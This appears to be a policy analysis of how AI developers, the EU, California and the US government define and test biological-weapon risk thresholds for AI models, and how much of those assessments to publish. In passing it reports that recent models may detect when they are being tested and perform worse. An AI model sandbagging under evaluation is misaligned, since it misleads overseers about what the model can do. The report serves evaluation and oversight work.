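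| | Dangerous projects flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Share of flagged projects that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent list | 12 of 20 | 100 | 11% |
| Broad category | 19 of 20 | 500 | 4% |

In this example, the category flags seven more dangerous projects and 400 more harmless ones, or about 57 harmless projects for each additional dangerous one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to a flagged project. If a review takes two weeks, the 400 harmless projects lose about 15 years of work in total. If each stops for a year, they lose 400 years. The category can therefore be a sensible trigger for a quick review, but using it to suspend projects would delay far more harmless work.

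The 2026 policy bans research in its seven categories if the risk of a dangerous outcome is "substantial", and requires a review if the risk is only potential. To decide whether a risk is potential, the United States Government asks whether relevant experts would expect the outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which one expert might take to mean 1% and another 20%. Researchers have to make the initial judgement themselves and confirm it in writing, and they can lose up to five years of federal funding if they fail to comply. Because of these penalties, a cautious scientist may avoid a whole area of research even if a reviewer would have approved the project.

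RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, defined criteria for deciding what counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. Such criteria should make reviewers more consistent, but criteria precise enough to settle every case would also have some of the weaknesses of a list, because a new kind of dangerous experiment might meet none of them.

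A vague category matters less in an AI assessment if assessors use it only to choose what to test. A false alarm then means more testing for the developer, whereas in research funding it can stop a laboratory's work. False alarms in AI assessments become just as serious when developers use test results to decide who can use a model, because filters and access limits also affect vaccine researchers.

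### The list comes back in the test

To test a category, someone has to choose specific tasks with answers an assessor can score, and those tasks usually involve specific organisms or molecules. Pannu and colleagues describe their categories as generic and say the next step is to turn them into targeted tests.

To assess capabilities, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggests reusing a public collection of 217 laboratory datasets that record how mutations affect proteins. Developers already use such data to measure their models' performance. The makers of ESM3, a protein model, used it to compare a version trained without potentially concerning viral data with one trained on everything. Leaving out that data worsened predictions about viral proteins without unduly affecting performance on other proteins, which is evidence that this safeguard had an effect.

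This test is meant to be independent of named pathogens, but each dataset describes a specific protein that somebody chose to study. The collection therefore reflects past research interests, much as the old biodefence lists reflected past weapons programmes. The score also measures both usefulness and danger, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to restrict the model. The Center accepts that someone would still have to weigh the benefits against the harms.

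A small set of tasks can also miss a capability altogether. Suppose a category covers 50 equally important tasks and a model can do five of them. If an assessor picks ten of the 50 at random, the test has a 31% chance of including none of the five. With 20 tasks, the chance falls to 7%. Concluding that a model lacks a capability therefore requires a much larger test than showing that it has one.

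Often the only way to find out whether a biological model's design works is to make it in a laboratory. Testing a dangerous capability this way would create the accident risk that the assessment is supposed to reduce. Assessors therefore have to use benign proxy tasks, and someone must decide which proxy is similar enough to the dangerous task.

As the objection says, these assessments still need specific test tasks, but an outdated task list causes fewer problems than an outdated list of regulated agents. Agents missing from an agent list are outside the rules, whereas the category being tested still applies when a test goes out of date, and assessors can replace the tasks without changing the policy. They can also keep the tasks secret or pick new ones for each model, which a government can't do with a law that people have to obey.

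### Tools that matter together

Even with better tasks, tests of individual models would also miss any capabilities that appear only when AI agents and biological tools are combined. The Frontier Model Forum warns in its July 2026 brief on these systems that combining them may create such capabilities.

Testing AI tools separately can badly understate their combined effect. In a hypothetical three-step project, a novice has an independent 10% chance of completing each step, and so a 0.1% chance of completing all three. Three AI tools each raise the chance at a different step to 90%. Any one tool raises the novice's chance of completing the project to 0.9%, but all three together raise it to about 73%.

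| What the novice uses | Chance of completing all three steps |
|---|---|
| No tools | 0.1% |
| Any one tool | 0.9% |
| Any two tools | 8.1% |
| All three tools | 72.9% |

If the threshold were 10%, each tool and each pair of tools would pass easily. No developer would have broken its own rules, yet a novice with all three tools would succeed almost three times out of four. Real combinations may succeed less often, because the steps are not independent and moving work from one tool to the next may introduce errors. But adding up the results of separate tests would still give a poor estimate of what the tools can do together.

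In their 2024 version, Pannu and colleagues proposed judging each capability by how likely it is to lead to high-consequence harm in combination with other advancing capabilities. This is the right test, but it requires forecasting those other capabilities. A developer can test a new model with today's tools, but if someone releases a better tool six months later, the result will be out of date even though the model hasn't changed.

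The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to test AI agents and biological tools together, including how well agents choose tools and carry out long sequences of work. In June 2026, RAND made an initial assessment of whether agents can select and use biological tools. Nobody can test every combination, so the Forum suggests choosing by how mature a tool is and how the agent that uses it behaves, and stresses that many tools pose little risk. Working backwards from the harm also helps, because assessors can start with the combinations that would cover several stages of a pathway.

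Responsibility is harder to assign. The Forum says that developers of the most advanced AI cannot monitor all biological tools, though they can watch how their own agents use them. The signs of misuse may be spread over many actions, such as running code and retrieving data, so a filter that checks one question and answer at a time could miss them. The Forum concludes from a RAND study published in July 2026 that protections built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough by themselves. It recommends coordinating safeguards across the AI model, the software that runs the agent, and the tools, with DNA screening as a further barrier.

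US research rules do little to fill this gap. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the result in a laboratory and the work meets the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor developments in AI and biology, but the policy does not require that group to test AI models, alone or in combination.

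## How do AI developers and governments define the harm they test for?

The US government's 2026 research policy sets no test for AI models, so most testing follows the developers' own thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a framework with thresholds for biology and chemistry, and promise certain safeguards once a model reaches one.

### What the companies' thresholds cover

The latest versions of three developers' safety frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July; Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April; and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its 2025 framework was still the foundation of its approach.

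| Threshold | Who gets help | What the help achieves | Scale of harm | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Significant help to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Keeps filters, access limits and security at least as strong as its present ones |
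| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Stands in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extends those protections to more uses, and advises policymakers on the most worrying pathways |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with basic relevant training | Meaningful help to create a known threat | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Puts strong safeguards in place before release |
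| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can work alone | Developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing a regulated or novel one without human involvement | As above, and possibly millions of deaths | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in Google's reference scenarios | "Severe", with no figure | Tightens security, and releases the model only after reviewing a written safety case |
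| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in Google's reference scenarios | "Significant but not severe" | Releases the model only after reviewing the remaining risk |

None of these thresholds specifies an organism. Of the four levels from public harm down to a named agent, all six thresholds mainly use the second, which describes a kind of actor and what that actor could do. They also include a scale of harm from the top level. OpenAI's Critical threshold also uses the bottom level, because it compares the novel threat with a category on a US government list of dangerous agents, and determining which threats are "regulated" requires an agent list. Google's reference scenarios presumably contain stages, but the framework doesn't describe them.

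The companies still use pathways to set or apply their thresholds. Google analyses the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets the critical level at the minimum capabilities a model would need. OpenAI tracks a type of capability only if it can identify a causal pathway to severe harm. Anthropic promises to identify specific pathways once a model reaches the novel-weapons threshold. The published thresholds don't specify a route, so a model can cross one by helping with a route nobody foresaw. The company may not notice if its tests cover only the foreseen routes.

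The scales of harm differ widely. An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California's law, but would fall below OpenAI's definition of severe harm and far below the COVID-19 comparison. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get the most attention, and that it has other safeguards for lesser harms. Google may have added its tracked level in April 2026 with such attacks in mind, but it gives no figure for "severe", so outsiders can't tell which of its two levels 500 deaths would fall under.

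Several thresholds are also vague about how many people must benefit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Among Righetti's 20 million science graduates, that would be 2,000 people or all 20 million. His own threshold avoids this ambiguity because it specifies a rise in the share who succeed.

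OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each measure a model's help against a fixed baseline, but their baselines differ. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, Google uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 for its novel-weapons threshold. If a team had a 20% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 30% with a 2023 model and 45% with a new one, the new model would add 25 percentage points on OpenAI's baseline and 15 on Anthropic's. Researchers can't easily give a control group the internet of 2021, so a trial will usually compare the model with today's internet.

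Google's critical level requires "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is ambiguous. Suppose a model adds a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that an outbreak kills 10 million people, so the additional expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year. The phrase could mean that those 1,000 deaths must themselves count as severe, or only that the possible outbreak must. Either way, expected harm depends on how many people would try to cause an outbreak. This is the number Righetti was least sure of, so Google has to either assume a value for it or leave it out.

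### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic and OpenAI treat help with known weapons separately from help with novel ones. The science behind known weapons already exists in publications and specialists' knowledge, and the main concern is that AI will let untrained people use it. For a novel weapon, the model would have to contribute to a new discovery, and the work would probably still take a capable team.

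Tests are much easier to build for known weapons than for novel ones. Specialists know what success looks like for a known weapon, so they can write questions with a marking scheme, pick harmless tasks that need similar skills, and compare novices with professionals. A novel weapon has no finished example, so nobody has an answer key or can choose harmless tasks by their similarity to the real work. This difficulty applies to OpenAI's Critical thresholds, which the company describes as covering new kinds of threat "with no ready precedent".

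Assessors therefore have to rely on expert opinion, which few people are qualified to give. If Anthropic is right that only hundreds of specialists have the relevant skills, any panel of judges will be small, and its members may disagree about a plan that none of them has seen tried.

Anthropic rewrote its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026. The earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that when Anthropic applied this wording to Claude Opus 4.7 in April, it conceded that, at face value, Opus 4.7 and many other models already gave such actors significant help. The company considered this reading too literal and said it would probably change the text.

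The new version's test is whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. It requires much more help from the model than before, but it also lowers the required scale of harm from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it. Anthropic said it made the change because the new wording better tracks the threat the company is concerned about.

The change is defensible, because a good search engine also gives scientists significant help. The new question may also be easier to test. Researchers could give a well-funded team a new but harmless problem, such as designing a useful protein, and see whether the team does as well with the model's help as with a leading specialist's. But a threshold is useful mainly because the company sets it in advance, and Anthropic changed this one after finding that its own model met the literal wording.

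The other two companies set different thresholds. OpenAI's Critical threshold also covers a model that could produce a known, regulated threat without human involvement, and Google has no separate threshold for novel weapons.

### How the companies have applied them

Anthropic and OpenAI first applied their lower thresholds as a precaution. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for non-novel weapons, so it treated the model as though it had. In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High capability, although Anterola and colleagues note that the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. Google concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its critical level. In the system card (safety report) it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic again treats the model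 as reaching the lower threshold.

Adding safeguards because of doubt is sensible when the possible harm is so large and the safeguards already exist. But Anthropic has admitted that it is hard to be confident whether a given model passes the lower threshold. Once a company treats every new leading model as above the threshold, the threshold no longer distinguishes between them, and what matters is whether the safeguards work. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to keeping these protections whatever its competitors do.

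For the higher threshold, Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of uncertainty. It described ruling that threshold out as "less clear" for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but did not treat either model as having crossed it. This may be because stronger safeguards affect more legitimate research.

The evidence behind these decisions is often limited. Anterola and colleagues collected results from Anthropic's uplift trials, in which people wrote laboratory protocols with or without a model. Before the trials, Anthropic had set a doubling of scores as its warning signal. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

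If the group without AI had averaged 30 points, a ratio of 1.97 would put the average with AI at about 59, one point short of the signal. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no margins of error, so the rise and the later dip could both be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues add that recent models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then perform worse.

Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview used experts' judgement as well as a test score. The model did better than three-quarters of the human participants on a test of biological design. Anthropic called this result a necessary but not sufficient sign of ability with novel weapons. But evaluators found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the higher threshold.

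Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, published that month, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

Developers can build in a safety margin. Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels so that it knows when a model may reach one before the next full assessment. Anthropic used to aim for a margin too, but in October 2024 it dropped the specific figure because its methods could not support confident predictions. Anthropic thought dropping the figure posed minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly as models grew. A margin is least useful when capabilities jump suddenly, because a large enough jump would take a model past the alert threshold and the critical level at once.

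A company can still test the finished model before releasing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company recognised during development that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company tightened its internal controls, confirmed the rating, and released the model in September with stronger safeguards. A sudden jump in biological capability might be discovered the same way, but no test for novel weapons is as clear as checking whether a model can break into a simulated network. Testing the finished model also comes too late to protect against theft or misuse during training.

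The Astra case also shows that a Critical rating does not have to stop a release. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and the company decides when they are adequate.

### What the law asks for

The European Union, California and the US federal government take three different approaches.

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. One of the four risks that signatories must always assess is that a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This includes making it significantly easier for malicious actors to get started, or significantly increasing the harm they could do. Signatories must write scenarios for each risk and define tiers of risk by what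 a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The Act's duties for the most capable models have applied since August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later.

The code doesn't specify a death toll or an agent. Because it includes accidents, it is closer than the companies' thresholds to the approach of Pannu and colleagues, who start from large-scale harm regardless of intent. Each company writes its own scenarios and tiers, so two signatories can both comply while testing for different things.

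California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets harm thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The law covers incidents such as a model giving expert-level help to create or release a biological weapon. Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it.

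The word "foreseeable" gives the forecasting question some legal weight, because a developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen a route it never modelled. A bigger weakness, which Anterola and colleagues point out, is that the law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework but not for falling short of a shared standard. A company with strict, precise thresholds therefore takes on more legal risk than one with loose thresholds. Anthropic may have avoided some of this risk by keeping the statutory definition out of its main policy, where it reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence. It deals with the California definition in separate documents.

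Federal arrangements are newer and less clear. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

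The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not disclose how the administration's AI testing framework works. Outsiders therefore can't check which biological harms federal testers look for, or what result would count against a model. This may change soon. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

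### Similar words, different tests

The three companies describe their lower thresholds in similar terms, as help to people with modest skills or resources. Anterola and colleagues warn that only the wording is similar, because each company relies largely on its own tests and its own judgement of the results.

This makes the companies' decisions hard to compare. Anthropic and OpenAI treated their leading models of 2025 as having reached the lower threshold, while Google decided that Gemini 3 Pro had not. Gemini may have been less capable in biology, Google's tests may have been harder, or Google may have required stronger evidence before deciding that a model had reached the threshold. Readers can't tell from the three conclusions alone which explanation is right, or whether Gemini was safer or more dangerous than the other companies' models.

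A case from cybersecurity is easier to interpret because two models were given the same test. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced the safeguards its framework required. Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold, so it required none. Ten attempts per model are too few to be sure that Mythos Preview was more capable, but it was clearly capable enough to meet OpenAI's definition of High.

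Inconsistent tests can also weaken safeguards through competition. Google may judge that a release adds little risk if a rival's model has reached the same level and has weaker protections. Even if each such judgement is correct, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them if every company reasons this way. Google would also need to know that the rival's model has reached the same level, which is hard to establish without a common test.

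Using different tests has some advantages. A flaw in a single shared test would mislead every developer, and they might all train their models to do well on that test. If two independent tests each miss 30% of dangerous models, using both would miss only 9%. But this works only if each model takes both tests. If each company runs only its own test on its own models, 30% of the dangerous ones still get through.

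For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab applied the same tests to 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In its framework, a red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line marks a concrete threat scenario that could lead to it. The lab describes each scenario by where the model is used, where the threat comes from and which ability makes it possible. Models below the yellow line can go into routine use, those between the lines need stronger safeguards, and those above the red line should not be developed or deployed further until the risk is lower.

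On the ladder, the red lines are at the top and the yellow lines are in the middle. Separating them has an advantage over a single threshold that combines an actor with a scale of harm, because people can revise the scenarios while still agreeing on the unacceptable outcome. Including the place of use also makes sense, since a model that anyone can download poses a different risk from the same model behind filters.

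In biology and chemistry, however, the lab, like other evaluators, could not rule out that most of the models were above the yellow line. It said that any firmer conclusion would need detailed threat modelling. Its tests of hazardous knowledge also measured how readily models refused to answer. Refusal matters much less for a downloadable model than for one behind a company's controls, because users can often remove the refusal behaviour. The results are also now well over a year old.

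### Could developers share a threshold?

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a common minimum threshold and a shared way to measure whether a model has reached it. Companies could set stricter thresholds but not looser ones. An outside auditor could then compare developers directly, and a regulator could eventually enforce the minimum.

They could propose a usable minimum for cybersecurity, but not for biology. No biological test meets all three requirements for a suitable test: room for models to improve, acceptance by researchers across the field, and coverage of the whole route to harm. The Virology Capabilities Test is the closest to a common standard, and both Anthropic and OpenAI use it. But GPT-5.5 scored about 52% on it, against about 22% for experts, so a threshold at expert level would no longer separate the leading models. The test also covers only part of the route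 to harm. Uplift trials cover more, but each developer designs its own and outsiders can't repeat them.

Anterola and colleagues instead describe what a biological minimum might look like once better evidence exists. Experts would estimate a range for how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine these estimates, much as Righetti's did. A model would cross the threshold if, at the 90th percentile of the results, it multiplied the chance of success by more than some figure, such as two. The help would also have to come at the practical stages that stop most people now, because models already do well at the planning stages.

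The 90th percentile makes the rule cautious, because a model crosses the threshold if there is at least a one-in-ten chance that it more than doubles success. It also makes the result depend on the quality of the evidence. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues roughly illustrates this, although it measured help with single tasks rather than a whole route. Its pooled estimate was a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, there is about a 13% chance that the true factor is above two, so the models of mid-2025 would have crossed the threshold. If the trial had been four times as large with the same central estimate, the chance would have been about 1%, and the models would not have crossed it.

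A company whose model offers little help could therefore avoid the threshold by running a bigger trial. That is a useful incentive, because a developer with poor evidence can currently call the result inconclusive. But the rule would still use a ratio and ignore the absolute chance of success.

The proposed minimum would also be well above the law's definition of a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues designed it for mass-casualty attacks, because the companies wrote their thresholds with those in mind, while California's definition also covers much smaller attacks. A model that made small attacks much easier could stay below the shared minimum and still create the risk the law describes. Anterola and colleagues accept this and present their minimum as a supplement to the legal definition. A regulator that wanted to cover both large and small attacks would need a second, lower threshold,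 perhaps like Google's tracked level but with a numerical value.

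## How much detail about a pathway should an assessment publish?

Outsiders could hold developers to a shared threshold only if the developers disclosed enough about their threat models and tests. A detailed threat model is easier to check than a vague one. If a company says which stage it thinks stops most attackers, an outside biologist can disagree with its choice. But someone planning an attack could read the same document and learn which stage to work on.

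Specialists call this kind of danger an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Some information is hazardous because it is specific, like the blueprint for a bomb, but a general idea can be enough for someone with the skill to work out the details. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, where drawing attention to information increases the risk even though it is already public.

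An assessment can leave out blueprints, but it can't easily avoid drawing attention to serious dangers, since its purpose is to identify them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) applies both concerns to AI models and warns that publishing test results could increase the risk the tests were meant to measure.

### The case for publishing

Openness lets other people find mistakes, which is one reason the committee behind the 2006 Institute of Medicine and National Research Council report supported it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example. OpenAI's o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test when asked to pick one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which helped create the test, recommends the harder task of finding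 every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Because OpenAI disclosed the format it had used, readers could see that the easier version might have hidden a real improvement.

People who protect the public also need to know what to prepare for. In September 2026, Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of its models that included cases involving biology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. The mirror-life warning had to be public to work, because it had to reach the scientists who might have made the organism.

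Secrecy can also hide weak evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, cites the case of Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. A company or researcher can also overstate a danger. Critics could tell that the 2023 exercise with students and chatbots lacked a comparison group only because they could see how the researchers had run it.

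### The case for holding back

A company can later publish a detail it withheld, but it can't undo publication. Pannu and colleagues warn that a hazardous AI-generated design, once public, can help people and countries that ignore the rules on DNA screening.

An invented example shows why this favours caution. Suppose that publishing a detail would bring 15 units of benefit, but that there is a 10% chance it is hazardous and would do 100 units of harm. Publishing now is worth, on average,

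15 − 0.1 × 100 = 5.

Waiting a year reduces the benefit to 10. But if specialists use the year to find out whether the detail is hazardous, the company can publish only if it is safe, which is worth

0.9 × 10 = 9.

Waiting is better, even though publishing immediately would on average do more good than harm. But if nobody investigates during the year, the delay loses benefit and gains nothing.

Several groups often hold the same information. If ten groups know a hazardous detail and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, there is a 65% chance that at least one will publish it. Groups therefore have a reason to agree on common rules, or at least to consult each other before publishing.

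Collecting scattered facts can create a hazard that none of them poses alone. According to Bostrom, this is because an attacker must search a huge number of options for the effective ones. Suppose five of 1,000 published ideas would work. Someone checking them in random order would need to check about 167, on average, to find one that works. If an expert review narrows the list to 20 that include all five, the average falls to 3.5. The review may contain no new facts, but it spares the attacker most of the search. A complete threat model can have the same effect.

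An al-Qaeda memo credited the group's enemies with drawing its attention to biological weapons, which suggests that the concern about publication alerting adversaries is realistic. But secrecy can also attract attention, because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Withholding a compilation may also become less useful as AI models get better at finding and sorting scattered publications themselves.

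### What partial disclosure lets outsiders check

The Frontier Model Forum proposes three levels of disclosure. The public would get the research question, the general methods, the main findings and the study's limitations. Fully specified threat models and detailed methods would go only to trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. Only those who need to act on specific weaknesses in a model would be told about them, at least until the developer had fixed them or a set period had passed.

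The Forum wants threat models for the most severe dangers to remain mostly private, even within trusted networks. This is understandable, but the pathways with the worst consequences would then get the least outside scrutiny.

Disclosure would also depend on the results. Some experts told the Forum that a company should disclose more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim and there is less to hide. A company whose model has crossed a threshold might publish little beyond an overall risk level. If companies follow this pattern, readers could infer from a report with little detail that the model is worth misusing. A company can reduce this problem by deciding, before it sees the results, which categories of information to withhold.

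Redaction lets readers follow an argument without its most sensitive details. McCaslin and colleagues suggest publishing one sample question from each test with the hazardous parts blacked out. Their invented example hides the organism and all the steps but still shows the kind of task, the length of a good answer, and that the question is about average in difficulty for the test. Readers can't check whether the answer is correct.

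Readers also need to know why an assessment leaves something out. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the public version omits proprietary information, information that could help threat actors, and preliminary analysis. Only the second is a security reason. Unless a company gives the reason for each redaction, readers can't tell whether the missing material is hazardous, proprietary, or preliminary.

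Publishing results without the test questions protects the test as well as the public, because developers could otherwise train models on the answers. Readers can still estimate a score's margin of error if they know the number of questions. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons. If a model got 20 of them right, or 61%, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way, so a later model that scored 70% might be no better. But Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether this test required planning and reasoning or only recalling facts.

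Assessments can publish much more detail when they test harmless substitute tasks. Hong and colleagues could publish their trial's design, success rates and margins of error because the laboratory work used low-risk materials. Outsiders can check nearly everything about such a trial except how closely the substitute resembles the dangerous task, because the researchers would have to describe the dangerous task to justify that comparison fully.

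### What do system cards leave out?

Reed and colleagues compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how testers had tried to get the best performance from the model, or a clear statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

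Security concerns explain only some of these gaps. A full account of how testers got better answers could help someone misuse the model, and the Forum's experts disagreed about whether to publish such details. But for versions of the same virology test, Google published margins of error without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each company evidently judged it safe to publish something another left out.

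Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison makes the model look better than it should. Even so, readers could not tell from Google's report that the model was performing near expert level.

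The three people who wrote this comparison also helped write the standard, and they accept that others might score the reports differently. They covered only three reports, from companies that were already among the most open, and had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. McCaslin and colleagues also stress that the standard measures reporting, so a company could meet every criterion with a badly designed test.

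*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from the research group Epoch AI, reached the harsher conclusion that the reports it examined gave too little information to interpret results from tests other than benchmarks. Benchmark results are clearer because the benchmarks' creators usually publish sample questions, even if the AI companies don't repeat them. Benchmarks made up about 80% of Google's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. Google's report still met fewer of the STREAM criteria than the best-reported tests from the other two companies, although its larger share of benchmarks should have made its tests the easiest to interpret.

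A developer can publish its judgement, and its doubts about that judgement, without publishing the sensitive evidence, as Anthropic did in 2026. Its February risk report has separate public sections on the threat model for known weapons, the abilities of its models, and its safeguards. In the June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said its overall judgement was much less clear than for earlier models and acknowledged that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

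*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a coding model from Meta, separates public tests from private ones and gives combined results. It concludes that the model performs no better in biology than similar models that anyone can download. This comparison helps readers judge whether the release adds to the risk, but it doesn't show whether any of these models is safe.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis of another Anthropic model, shows how much readers can do with a detailed system card. The reviewers agreed that the model probably had not reached the company's threshold for novel weapons, but noticed that the decision relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed help with chemical weapons. They also suspected that one automated test had underestimated the model, because the people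 it competed against had two to ten times the resources. That estimate is rough, since the wages and prices they quote suggest 6 to 15 times, but they could raise the problem only because Anthropic had published the resource limits it set for the model and for the people.

### Who can see the rest?

Experts with access to the private evidence can check parts of an assessment that the public can't. That is how the National Research Council's reviewers found the faulty formula in the Department of Homeland Security's classified assessment. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that AI developers share any details they withhold from publication with an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement of what it found.

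Readers still have to decide how far to trust the reviewer. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that a company's conclusion is sound. If the reviewer would endorse 95% of sound conclusions and 30% of unsound ones, an endorsement raises that chance to 88%. If the reviewer would instead endorse 90% of unsound conclusions, it rises only to 71%. An endorsement is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from a reviewer who is willing to disagree in public. For example, after Anthropic gave METR non-public material on the risk of AI automating research, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported its case.

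Review of biological evidence is less consistent. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 cite a SecureBio assessment of a recent Anthropic risk report as a good example, but found no sign that an outside group had assessed Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological abilities before release, though Anthropic's system card says METR tested the model for other risks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can now demand an outside audit of its risk reports. It had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* in 2026, even though one report contained a redacted incident that the public couldn't assess.

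How useful an outside review is also depends on how much the company shows the reviewers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels of access. At the minimal level, reviewers get only a general account of the company's own tests. More access would help them check the company's claims, but would increase the chance of a leak and take more staff time. A published review should therefore state what the reviewers saw as well as what they concluded.

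Under a voluntary agreement from March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also share information with each other about flaws in their models, threats to those models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use the information only for specified safety and security purposes, such as designing tests. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that the companies have used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions that could have either legitimate or harmful purposes.

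The Forum says the agreement has led to concrete safety improvements but gives no figures, so outsiders can check little beyond its rules. It also argues that sharing information should not automatically trigger a legal duty to report it, because companies would then share less. They probably would, but without an automatic duty, a rival company could learn about a dangerous capability before any regulator does.

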